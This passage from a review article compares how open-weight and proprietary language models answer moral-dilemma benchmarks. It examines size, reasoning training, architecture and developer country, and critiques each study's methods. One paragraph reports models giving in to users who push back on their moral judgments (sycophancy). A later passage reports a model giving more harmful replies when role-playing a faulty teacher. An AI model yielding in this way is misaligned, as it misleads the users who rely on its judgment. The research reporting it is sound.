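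A model that answers at random would have a distance of about 1.2, the same as the open-weight median. Part of the original gap may therefore come from small models that cannot apply any preference consistently, rather than from models with different priorities. This is consistent with Oh and Demberg's finding that Llama 2 7B changed its answers far more often than Llama 3.1 70B.

### Updates that move in both directions

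Two models of the same size from the same developer often differed in how closely they matched the human answers, so size is not the whole explanation.

| Model line | Access | Distance from human answers, oldest version first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7–8 billion | Open-weight | Llama 2: 1.1; Llama 3: 0.8; Llama 3.1: 1.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Open-weight | Llama 3: 0.7; Llama 3.1: 0.7; Llama 3.3: 0.8 |
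| Gemma, 2 billion | Open-weight | Gemma: 1.1; Gemma 1.1: 1.2; Gemma 2: 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | Proprietary | 3: 1.2; 3.5: 0.9; 3.5, October 2024 update: 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | April 2024 preview: 0.9; later versions: up to 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 2023 versions: 0.7–0.8; January 2024: 0.6; April 2024: 0.8 |

The distance doubled from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, although both are open-weight models of the same size. Changes in training must be responsible, but Ahmad and Takemoto's design cannot show which ones.

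Some of these shifts may have little to do with morality. Two early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (an AMCE of −0.7), while the next version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). Oh and Demberg found that this method always puts passengers under the same label. The AMCE would therefore have shifted in the same way if the update had changed only which label Flash tended to pick.

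A model's preferences can also change a lot while its overall distance from human preferences stays about the same. GPT-3.5's overall distance stayed between 0.7 and 0.9, but its March 2023 version strongly favoured people who obeyed the traffic signal (an AMCE of 0.7), while later versions were close to neutral. Humans are between 0.3 and 0.4 on this attribute, so the old and new versions are about equally far from them in opposite directions.

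### An untested explanation for saving more lives

Many of the 52 models gave more weight than people do to the number of lives saved. GPT-4's AMCE for this factor was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for humans. Ahmad and Takemoto think this probably comes from Western individualistic and utilitarian values in the training data. They could not test this explanation because the paper names no model from a Chinese developer and most developers keep their training data private.

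The human comparison group creates a second difficulty. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, notes that the volunteers in the original experiment came mostly from Western countries. Western values in the training data might explain why a model shares those volunteers' preferences, but not why its preferences are much stronger than theirs.

### A larger sample with Chinese models

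Takemoto's 2026 study repeats the test on 75 model configurations, counting some models twice, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. They range from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters and include two Chinese families, Qwen and DeepSeek. The correlation between size and distance was stronger than before, at −0.73, and followed a power law:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would require a model about a thousand times larger (2^10 = 1,024). The change from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B therefore matters as much as a thousandfold change in size. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

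To account for related models, Takemoto also fitted a statistical model that gave each family (DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a fifth group for everything else) its own starting level and its own slope for size. The effect of size remained about as strong. Release date explained nothing more once size was included, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to rule out gradual improvement.

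These results strengthen the case that size matters. The analysis does not include access as a variable, so it cannot show that access is irrelevant. It groups GPT and Claude with Mistral's open-weight models in the fifth group, and it uses outside estimates of GPT's and Claude's sizes. Larger models also tend to get bigger budgets and more careful training, and Takemoto acknowledges that his method cannot fully separate these from size. The question about Western training data remains open because he analyzes the overall distance and does not compare how much weight Chinese and Western models give to the number of lives.

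On other tests too, a gap caused by model size can look like one caused by whether a model is open-weight or proprietary. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) measured how often models that interpret images gave in to a user who pushed back on their moral judgment. In scenarios about reciprocity, the open-weight models gave in about 50% of the time and the proprietary ones 9%. But six of the eight open-weight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. It would be fairer to compare the proprietary models with only the other two, which have 32 and 38 billion.

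### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) uses expert rubrics to grade a model's reasoning rather than how closely its choices match people's. Its 1,000 scenarios include everyday requests for advice and cases in which an AI system must act on its own. In one scenario, an AI tutor at a chess academy notices, two weeks before a championship, that the best students have come to depend on its suggestions. It must decide whether to give them less of the help their parents are paying for.

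An expert in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for each scenario and a second expert reviewed them. One criterion for the chess case is that the answer should link the students' weaker independent thinking to worse tournament results. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. An answer earns the weight of every good point it includes and every bad point it avoids, and the score is the percentage of the total weight earned. With criteria weighted +3, +2 and −1, an answer that includes the first point, misses the second and avoids the third earns 4 of 6, or 67%.

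OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b did the grading. On a sample of 100 scenarios, it agreed with the experts' labels about as well as a second expert did. The standard comes from a narrow group, since 83% of the 53 experts were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

*MoReBench* tests 14 reasoning models, eight proprietary and six open-weight, on 500 of the scenarios. Each model has one score for its *thinking trace* (the steps it writes before answering) and another for its final answer. A third score adjusts for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. The table shows seven of the models.

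| Model | Access | Thinking trace | Final answer | Final answer, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | Proprietary | 61.3 | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Proprietary | 50.9 | 65.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 36.1 | 74.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Open-weight | 50.8 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 53.0 | 73.9 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 64.5 | 72.9 | 17.3 |
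| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 69.8 | 77.6 | 12.9 |

Across all 14 models, thinking traces average 61 for the open-weight models and 51 for the proprietary ones. This gap may not reflect an advantage for open-weight models, because the two groups' traces are different kinds of text. Open-weight models show their actual steps, while the services for proprietary models usually show only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries scored 36 and its final answers 74, so the summaries probably leave out much of the reasoning. Without the three Gemini models, the gap in trace scores falls from 10 points to 2.

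The final answers are easier to compare. The open-weight models average 73.6 on these and the proprietary models 71.4, but adjusting the scores for length reverses the order, with the proprietary models at about 18 and the open-weight models at about 14. Claude's answers are by far the shortest, and the two Claude models go from the lowest scores before the adjustment to the highest after it. The developer's country matters here too. OpenAI's two open-weight models average 70.8 before the adjustment, slightly below the proprietary group, so the open-weight lead comes entirely from the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

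Performance on general tests did not predict these scores well. *MoReBench* compares the scores with results on mathematics, programming, difficult academic questions and users' preferences between chatbots. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for thinking traces and from −0.12 to 0.43 for final answers. With only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so these results don't rule out a moderate relationship. All 14 are also strong models. A sample that included weak ones might show that good moral reasoning requires some general ability, even if more ability doesn't help beyond a certain point.

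Size did not reliably predict the scores either. In several families, the smaller model had the better thinking trace, possibly because it wrote out more of its steps. In the final answers, the larger Qwen3 and Claude models scored slightly higher than the smaller ones according to the results table, though the accompanying text reverses the order. The larger GPT-oss model scored lower than the smaller one. These results don't contradict Takemoto's findings, because his smallest models have less than a billion parameters, while the smallest open-weight model in *MoReBench* has 20 billion. He also measured how closely models resemble the average volunteer, whereas *MoReBench* measures how well they satisfy a philosopher's rubric.

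### Similar profiles, unstable answers

A third kind of test measures which values a model favours. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each of six moral foundations. Its version of the theory has a single foundation for fairness, calls purity "sanctity" and adds liberty. In one dilemma, a manager at a software company discovers a security flaw that could expose users' data. The care option is to warn the users at once and help them protect themselves, the loyalty option is to fix the problem quietly with the team, and the authority option is to follow instructions from senior management.

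Nine models responded to the dilemmas, seven proprietary (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and two open-weight (Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). When the models could choose among all six actions, most had similar profiles. GPT-4o chose fairness 33% of the time, care 29%, purity 7% and loyalty 4%. For Llama 3.1 405B the figures were 34%, 31%, 9% and 4%. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which chose authority in 37% of the dilemmas, compared with 8% for Llama 3.1 405B. Both Llama models are open-weight and come from the same company, so whether a model's weights are open cannot explain a difference that large between them.

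The profiles changed with the format of the question. In another version, the models saw one action at a time and answered whether they would take it. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the purity actions, although it had picked purity only 7% of the time when it had alternatives. A model can accept several actions and still prefer one, but the order of the values changed too. GPT-4o chose fairness most often and purity second to last among six options, but with one action at a time, purity ranked second and fairness second to last. Researchers using different formats could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of these two values GPT-4o favors.

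Jotautaitė and colleagues attribute the shared profile to the models' origins in Western industrialised countries, but they tested no models from elsewhere for comparison. GPT-4o also wrote the dilemmas and rated their quality. If it made the care and fairness options more convincing than the others, every model would appear to favour care and fairness.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) covers ten newer models, six of them Chinese. Each model compared about 1,700 pairs of acts, and the results were converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Acts associated with purity had the lowest average rating in all ten models, and those associated with authority had the highest in eight. The average ratings of the four American proprietary models are within nine points of those of the open-weight DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models on every foundation. In chess,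 a nine-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to only about 51%. Individual models differ by up to 23 points, which would raise the expected score to about 53%.

This result weakens the Western explanation, because the Chinese models have a similar profile. The profile also differs from the one in the earlier study, with authority ranked highest instead of care and fairness. The models have similar profiles within each test, but the profile they share seems to depend on the test.

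Averaging may exaggerate even that agreement. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. They checked whether the choices were *transitive*. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disobedience, it should also judge cruelty worse than disobedience. Otherwise no ranking of the three can describe its choices. They repeated the test on 12 sets of choices per model, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

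When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 had nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Only 36 of the 60 individual sets fitted a single ranking. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek matched the proprietary models' averaged pattern, but Llama 4's choices formed no consistent ranking even when averaged.

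Other small samples show how much open-weight models differ. Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues gave trolley problems to three of them and found that Mistral intervened too readily compared with people, Qwen intervened less, and Llama was in between. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which tests ways of prompting models for moral judgments, includes Llama 3.3 70B as a check on its mainly proprietary sample. The paper cautions that one open-weight model cannot support a general claim about the rest.

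### What a researcher can do with open weights

Whether a model's weights are open may have little effect on its moral answers, but it greatly affects what researchers can learn about them. The simplest advantage of a downloaded model is that it doesn't change, whereas a product name such as GPT-3.5 can cover several versions that answer quite differently.

A researcher with a local copy of a model can also remove chance from its answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight Chinese model. The model's answers varied considerably between forms of a question, but the median variation within a single form was zero, so the differences between forms came from the wording rather than random noise. According to the paper, results from its two open-weight models don't show that this inconsistency is typical of open-weight models.

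Many developers of open-weight models also release the base version, so researchers can test a model before and after post-training. Takemoto mostly left base models out, because they often respond unreliably to conversational questions.

Open weights also let researchers read a model's *activations*, the numbers its internal layers compute while processing a text. A researcher can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict something about the text from these numbers alone. If a probe can distinguish stories about betrayal from stories about cruelty, the activations contain that information. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Karami and colleagues in which probes could identify moral foundations, most clearly in the middle layers. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) applies probes to Llama and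 Qwen. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information in its verdict. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes, which also requires the weights.

Researchers can make a similar change to the written reasoning. In one *MoReBench* experiment, they replaced a model's own thinking trace with an expert's argument for the opposite action. GPT-oss-120b then changed its choice about 81% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 92%. When the expert's argument supported the model's original choice, they changed it only 2% and 10% of the time, so the content of the trace affected their decisions. This experiment requires control over the text between the question and the answer, which proprietary model services usually don't allow.

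Researchers can also retrain an open-weight model. *Geometry of Values* (2026) describes small models trained on dilemmas that set one value against another, such as autonomy against honesty. Subtracting the original weights from the retrained ones shows what the training changed, and the study combines several of these differences to adjust a model's priorities without training it again from the start. The retrained models were also less influenced by the order of the options. Some developers of proprietary models sell retraining as a service, but customers don't receive the new weights, so they can't combine weight differences in this way.

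### What a proprietary service hides

A proprietary service may add instructions or filters that the researcher cannot see, so a refusal to answer a dilemma could come from the model's training or from a separate filter. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused self-driving-car dilemmas in early tests because of built-in safety mechanisms. It also cautions that safety training already influences commercial models such as GPT-4o. Open-weight models refuse too, but a researcher who runs one locally knows that no outside filter is involved.

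Services also differ in how much numerical detail they return, and a study can be forced to exclude a proprietary model if its service returns too little. Wasson and colleagues read each model's preference from the probabilities it gave to the possible first words of its answer, because these show how strongly a model leans towards an option in a single query. The services for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok provided the probabilities, but Anthropic's did not, so the study had to leave Claude out.

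Researchers don't always use the advantages of open weights. *CORDA* (2026), a test of how models prioritise different harms, accessed all ten of its models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. This made it easier to use the same settings for every model. But a provider may run a compressed copy of an open-weight model or change its software without notice, which leaves researchers with some of the same uncertainty they face with a proprietary service.

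Running a large model locally requires expensive hardware, so detailed studies tend to use small models. On Takemoto's evidence, small models' moral judgments also vary most and differ most from people's. Findings about how a model with 8 billion parameters works internally may not apply to one with several hundred billion, whether or not its weights are open.

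## Architecture and training to reason

Size accounted for about half of the variation between models in Takemoto's larger sample, so other causes may also matter. Researchers often name architecture as one, but they use the word to mean different things. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Pull or Not to Pull?* that prompts often shape a model's behaviour more than "architecture alone", although they mainly compared models with and without reasoning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, write of "reasoning architecture". Training a model to reason changes its parameters but not the network's design, so the effects of reasoning training and architecture need to be tested separately.

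### The design of the network

In the strict sense, a model's architecture is the set of operations its network performs on a text and the order in which it performs them. Nearly all the models in moral research are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it, and a second step processes each token separately. Developers settled on this design because it handles all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training on huge collections affordable, and because the models kept improving as they got larger. Since GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use this basic design, comparing them can't show what effect it has.

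Models differ mainly in whether they are dense or mixture-of-experts. A *dense* model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, uses every parameter to process every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each token. The name "expert" is misleading, because the blocks' roles emerge in training and nobody assigns one block to ethics and another to law.

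This variation also means that "size" can refer to either a model's total parameters or the parameters it uses for each token. Qwen3-235B is more than three times as large as Llama 3.1 70B by the first measure and less than a third as large by the second. A study that relates size to moral answers has to choose one of these measures.

There is no obvious reason why a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text should make different moral judgments. A proper test would train both the same way and give them the same dilemmas. Qwen3 comes close to offering such a pair, with a 32-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* includes only the mixture-of-experts model from this pair.

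Jiang and colleagues' study, which scored models' moral reasoning from 1 to 3, allows a cruder comparison. The four mixture-of-experts entries (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two modes of Qwen3-235B) range from 1.97 to 2.81 in English and average about 2.4. The eight dense models range from 1.99 to 2.75 and also average about 2.4. This shows no sign of an effect from using mixture-of-experts, but the evidence is weak because the mixture-of-experts models are much larger by total parameters and come from only two developers.

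### What training to reason changes

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its steps, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so if a model's moral answers change after this training, the change is probably in large part a side effect of training on other subjects.

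Training a model to reason is different from having it write out its reasoning steps on a given question. Users can switch reasoning on or off in Qwen3-235B. Both modes use the same trained parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of writing out the steps but not the effect of the training. Measuring the effect of the training requires comparing two versions of one base model, only one of which was trained to reason.

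### One model in two modes

Jiang and colleagues used the Qwen3 switch in a study of models playing a teacher. Their 88 dilemmas include whether to break the rules to give a student a second chance, and whether to protect a colleague or raise a concern with a supervisor. The model had to describe its decision and explain it.

Nine specialists in education and ethics then sorted each answer into one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels of moral development, with the majority deciding. *Pre-conventional* reasoning appeals to punishment or self-interest and scores 1. *Conventional* reasoning appeals to other people's approval or to rules and social order and scores 2. *Post-conventional* reasoning appeals to fairness, a social contract or universal principles, even when these conflict with a rule, and scores 3. A model with 30% conventional and 70% post-conventional answers would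 score 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7.

| Type of conflict | Dilemmas | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for students or keeping to formal rules | 29 | 2.62 | 2.79 |
| Distributive justice or school standards | 13 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Confidentiality or school rules | 12 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| Loyalty to colleagues or school norms | 18 | 2.61 | 2.89 |
| Family wishes or educational standards | 16 | 2.69 | 2.94 |
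| Overall | 88 | 2.68 | 2.81 |

The overall gain of 0.13 is small. If none of the answers was pre-conventional, about 11 more of the 88 answers counted as post-conventional with reasoning, raising their share from 68% to 81%. Reasoning slightly lowered the score in the one category where the model already had the maximum.

Jiang and colleagues call this gain significant and treat it as evidence of a causal link, but the tests in their statistical appendix cover other comparisons. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap between 68% and 81% would have a p-value of about 0.05, so the gain could be due to chance. However, the reasoning mode scored between 2.80 and 2.86 at all five temperature settings tested, so an unusually lucky run is unlikely.

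The baseline is less reliable. The model's scores with reasoning off are identical in the English and Chinese results, to two decimal places, in all five categories. No other model's scores match like this, and several models' overall scores differ by almost a full point between the languages. A copying error seems the most likely explanation. If the scores were copied from the Chinese results, the English comparison has no valid baseline. The study also cut off all answers at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. If the written-out reasoning counted towards that limit, some answers in the reasoning mode may have ended before the model reached its decision.

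A second pair in the same study shows the opposite effect in English. Alibaba built QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.74 in English and QwQ scored 2.00, a drop more than five times as large as Qwen3's gain. In Chinese, QwQ scored higher, 2.88 to 2.72. The two models differ in all of their post-training, not only in reasoning, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the switch does. Still, the English result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning raises the score.

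The seven entries labelled as reasoning models also scored higher on average than the seven others (2.52 against 2.38, with a reported p-value of 0.018). These averages match the averages over all five temperature settings, which suggests that the test counted each model five times, even though runs of the same model are not independent. The same kind of test on the 14 overall scores at temperature zero gives a p-value of about 0.3.

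### OLMo with and without training to reason

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared training methods using OLMo, Ai2's open-source model family. Ai2 releases an Instruct version, tuned to follow instructions, and a Think version, trained to reason. The study tested both versions at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with identical prompts.

In each dilemma, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes vary in severity, with assaults ranging from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. The model answers one of three questions, each with 432 prompts: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. The six models in the main experiment, all from other developers, nearly always answered that reporting is right and that they would do it, but predicted that people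 report only about half the time.

The four OLMo models varied much more. The share of prompts in which they would report the crime themselves ranged from 53% to 99%. That share differed between the Instruct and Think versions by more than 35 points at one size and by less than 10 at the other. The models' predictions about people differed even more, with two models expecting people to report the crime in about three quarters of cases and the other two in only about 12%.

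Training to reason therefore had no consistent effect on these answers. The paper concludes only that post-training and size together are associated with the size of the gap between a model's view of what is right and its prediction of what people do, and that the pattern is not uniform. The design is stronger than a comparison of different companies' products, but it doesn't isolate reasoning completely, because the Instruct and Think versions learned from different post-training data and the larger models belong to a later release, OLMo 3.1, than the smaller ones.

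### Trolley problems with a wider sample

Ding and colleagues compared models from more companies, but with less experimental control. Fourteen models each answered 27 trolley problems under ten different instructions, for a total of 3,780 decisions. One instruction was neutral, and the others told the model to follow a principle such as utilitarianism, fairness or loyalty to family. The problems range from the classic choice between five lives and one to a choice between five lives and the Mona Lisa. The public has cast more than 100 million votes on them.

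Reasoning raised the share of cases in which Qwen pulled the lever from 59% to 66%, and raised Gemini's share by the same seven points. In the table of answers under the neutral instruction, Qwen without reasoning pulled the lever in 16 of 27 problems, or 59%. On that basis, seven points is a difference of about two problems. The total of 3,780 answers allows for only one per prompt, so random variation between runs could easily produce such a gap.

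The classification of models is also uncertain. One table lists Grok-3 as a reasoning model and Grok-3 Mini as an ordinary one, and another reverses them. The OpenAI comparison is between GPT-4o and separate products such as o3, which may differ from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning.

Ding and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably bring models closer to public opinion. The best-matching models agreed with the majority of voters on only 59% of the problems. The paper describes Claude Sonnet's change from 56% to 59% as a decrease, so the two figures may be reversed, but either way the difference is one problem out of 27.

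The match with voters may not mean much in any case, because the paper prints several problems without stating what pulling the lever would do. One mentions only that a trolley is heading towards five sentient robots. Another is listed as a choice about saving five lobsters but discussed as a choice between the lobsters and a cat. If the models saw the printed wording and the public voted on fuller versions, they were answering different questions.

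The instructions had a much larger effect than reasoning. On average, models pulled the lever in 82% of cases when told to follow utilitarianism and in 31% when told to put family loyalty first. That 51-point difference is based on hundreds of answers per instruction, so it is far more reliable than a seven-point difference between two versions of one model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and two small models

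*What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (Wu and Deng, 2025) found a much bigger difference between a reasoning model and two ordinary ones, but with far weaker controls. The study used 12 realistic stories from psychological research, each in four versions. A moral norm forbids the action in two versions and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the benefits of acting outweigh the costs in one version and are smaller than the costs in the other.

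This design helps with a problem in ordinary trolley studies, where someone who refuses to act may be following a rule or may simply prefer to do nothing. Wu and Deng separated these with the *CNI model*, named after its three parameters. It assumes that a respondent decides by the consequences with probability C. If not, the respondent follows the norm with probability N. If neither applies, the respondent falls back on inaction with probability I and on action otherwise. When the norm forbids an action whose costs exceed its benefits, the only route to accepting it is the last one:

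P(accept) = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

For DeepSeek-R1, the fitted values were 0 for C and about 0.21 for both N and I, which gives a predicted rate of about 62% (0.79 × 0.79), compared with an actual rate of 58%. The table shows how often each model accepted the action when deciding alone and unobserved.

| Model | Forbidden, benefits greater | Forbidden, costs greater | Required, benefits greater | Required, costs greater | Inaction (I) |
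|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0.21 |

A value of 0.5 for I would mean no preference between acting and not acting. DeepSeek-R1 leaned strongly towards action and the other two models towards inaction. R1 also accepted far more of the forbidden actions than the other two did, including those whose harms outweighed their benefits, and its value for C was zero, which means it showed no sensitivity to consequences. A well-known theory in psychology links deliberate thought to utilitarian judgments, but it doesn't explain R1's lean towards action, because it would predict that reasoning made R1 more sensitive to consequences.

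A tendency to say "yes" would produce the same result, because accepting the action always meant answering "yes". The CNI model can't separate a preference for acting from a preference for that word. Using stories in which answering "no" meant choosing to act would distinguish the two.

The difference between the models is too large to dismiss as noise, though the study has far fewer independent answers than trials. Wu and Deng gave each model every dilemma ten times, but at temperature zero, where the repeats are nearly identical. Almost all the acceptance rates are multiples of one twelfth, so each percentage in the table is effectively based on 12 answers. R1 accepted about eight of the 12 forbidden actions in one version and about seven in the other, while Llama accepted about one in each and Qwen accepted none.

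Reasoning is only one of several possible causes. The three models come from different developers and differ in training data, post-training and age, with R1 the newest. Wu and Deng give sizes for Qwen and Llama but not for R1, which they ran locally using the program Ollama. Ollama offers the full 671-billion-parameter model and, under the same name, several much smaller ones that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. The R1 in the study could be hundreds of billions of parameters larger than the other two models, or it could be a retrained model related to one of them.

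### Whether reasoning changes the verdict

A model could write out its reasons and then give the verdict it would have given anyway. An average rate can't show whether this happens, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The models' individual answers in Ding and colleagues' study are more informative. Under the neutral instruction, the two versions of Qwen gave different verdicts in about seven of the 27 problems, with some changes towards pulling the lever and others away from it. The number was about five for Claude Sonnet 4 and about three for Gemini. Some of these differences are probably random, but the study has no repeated runs to show how many.

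*MoReBench* provides firmer evidence. It replaced the models' thinking with an expert's argument for the opposite action, and GPT-oss-120b and DeepSeek R1 usually changed their choice. What a reasoning model writes before answering can therefore determine its verdict. The experiment does not show whether the steps a model writes unprompted often lead it away from its initial inclination. A direct test would give one model the same dilemmas many times in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes, then count the dilemmas on which its verdicts differ more often between modes than within one.

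Ding and colleagues, like Elkins and Chun, asked for the verdict before the explanation. The explanation contradicted the verdict in 8% of answers under the neutral instruction and in 14% when the model had to follow deontology. Explanations given after the verdict are poor evidence of how a model reached it.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) analyse how models reason about more than 600 trolley problems. They separate the scenario, the reasoning and the decision, and classify the reasons in each reasoning trace as consequentialist or deontological.

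*The Morality of Probability* suggests that reasoning models differ from other models more in their explanations than in their underlying priorities. In its test of six American and Chinese models on 18 dilemmas, the reasoning models responded more to context and explained themselves more fully, while the others gave more uniform judgments. Yet all six rated outcomes based on care and virtue as the most moral and consistently marked down libertarian ones. Since the two groups contain different models, the contrast in explanations may come from something other than reasoning.

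### Better reasoning or more academic wording

A higher stage score could also reflect vocabulary. The rating guide from Jiang and colleagues illustrates conventional reasoning with "Rules exist to keep order, so I follow them", and post-conventional reasoning with a sentence about making exceptions when fairness requires it. A model that mentions fairness, dignity and principles in every answer would look post-conventional even if those words did not affect its decision. Reasoning models may have learned to write this way because their training rewards stating considerations explicitly.

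The study partly addresses the concern that its raters responded to vocabulary rather than reasoning. The raters hold or are studying for doctorates in relevant fields, and they had instructions to judge the dominant reasoning in each answer. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that they applied the same standard, which could have been based on vocabulary.

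The pattern of scores adds to the doubt. In English, five of the 14 entries score within 0.03 of 2, meaning that the raters classed almost every answer as conventional. The other nine all score above 2.5. Baichuan2-7B, a small model from 2023, scores 2.65, far above DeepSeek-V3 at 2.00 and Qwen2.5-72B at 1.99, yet it is unlikely to reason better about ethics than those much stronger models. A difference in how the models phrase or format their answers would more easily explain the two clusters. Researchers could test this by having an editor rewrite the answers in plain language, with the same reasons but no technical terms, and asking new raters to score them.

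In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise the same objection as Kilov and colleagues to tests that mainly check whether answers match human judgments. Stage scores avoid part of this objection because they grade reasons rather than verdicts, but they still measure a single written answer to a ready-made dilemma.

Jiang and colleagues' other experiment shows that a stage score may predict little about behaviour. They told each model to play a teacher with a fault, such as laziness or offensiveness, and gave it a student's message. Raters judged whether the reply was harmful. Qwen3-235B gave harmful replies to 68% of the 100 prompts with reasoning off and 89% with reasoning on. For teachers who go along with students' inappropriate requests, the figure rose from 0% to 56%. These increases are much larger than the gain in stage score, and they are the opposite of what "higher moral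 development" would suggest.

Reasoning may not have made the model's moral judgment worse. The prompt told the model to play a bad teacher, and a model that reasons before answering may play the part more convincingly. Asking it afterward, outside the role, whether the reply was acceptable would show whether its judgment had changed or only its compliance with the instruction.

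## Models built in China and in the United States

Researchers often treat a developer's country as a cause of its models' moral answers, but support for this explanation has weakened as studies have compared more models. In 2024, a study of four models concluded that Chinese systems lean towards collectivist values. By the end of 2025, a study of 20 had found that both Chinese and American models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Differences also vary by question. Chinese and American models differed by about 30 points on Wu and colleagues' surrogacy question, but not on their firearms question.

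### Four early models and 30 students

The 2024 study, by Liu and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because its four models date from 2023. It began with 514 words for wrongdoing from a Chinese moral dictionary. GPT-3.5 wrote a scenario for each word, and Ernie rewrote the ones that GPT-3.5 had refused or misunderstood, many of them based on Chinese idioms. The researchers discarded scenarios with logical errors, leaving 472, all in Chinese. In the scenario for "sham marriage", a divorced mother cannot afford her sick child's treatment but could get it free by entering a sham marriage with a foreign national. She must choose between the principle of honesty, which supports refusing, and those of family and love, which support agreeing.

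Each choice counted as a win for the chosen option's principles over the other's, and a method related to the Bradley–Terry model ranked the principles based on these wins. Ernie ranked public safety and social order highly, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as collectivist. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro ranked respect for individual wishes highly, which they interpreted as individualist. But Ernie also ranked independence near the top, which fits poorly with a collectivist reading. The rankings are also based on little data. The scenarios contain 944 options, each linked to one or two of 184 principles, so an average principle appears in only about five to ten options.

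Thirty Chinese university students answered the same scenarios. GPT-3.5 and Gemini made choices more similar to the students' than the Chinese models did, although the Chinese models should have matched best if they had absorbed Chinese values. ChatGLM2-6B's ranking of principles was closest to the students', but Liu and colleagues had first removed every choice that a model marked as "not very certain", which excluded 43% of ChatGLM's choices and none of the other models'. The students don't look especially collectivist. Their top ten principles included honesty, charity, care and respect for personal dignity, but not public safety or social order.

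The Chinese models were also less certain of their choices, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a Chinese preference for moderation and dialectical thinking. Their other results point to a simpler explanation. Before presenting the scenarios, they asked each model whether the act named by each dictionary word was moral, then asked again with the word negated.

| Model | Judged the act immoral | Consistent under both wordings | Same choice in three identical rounds | "Extremely certain" of its choice |
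|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 74% | 58% | 56% | 12% |
| Ernie | 69% | 53% | 98% | 3% |
| Gemini Pro | 85% | 68% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 84% | 89% | 52% |

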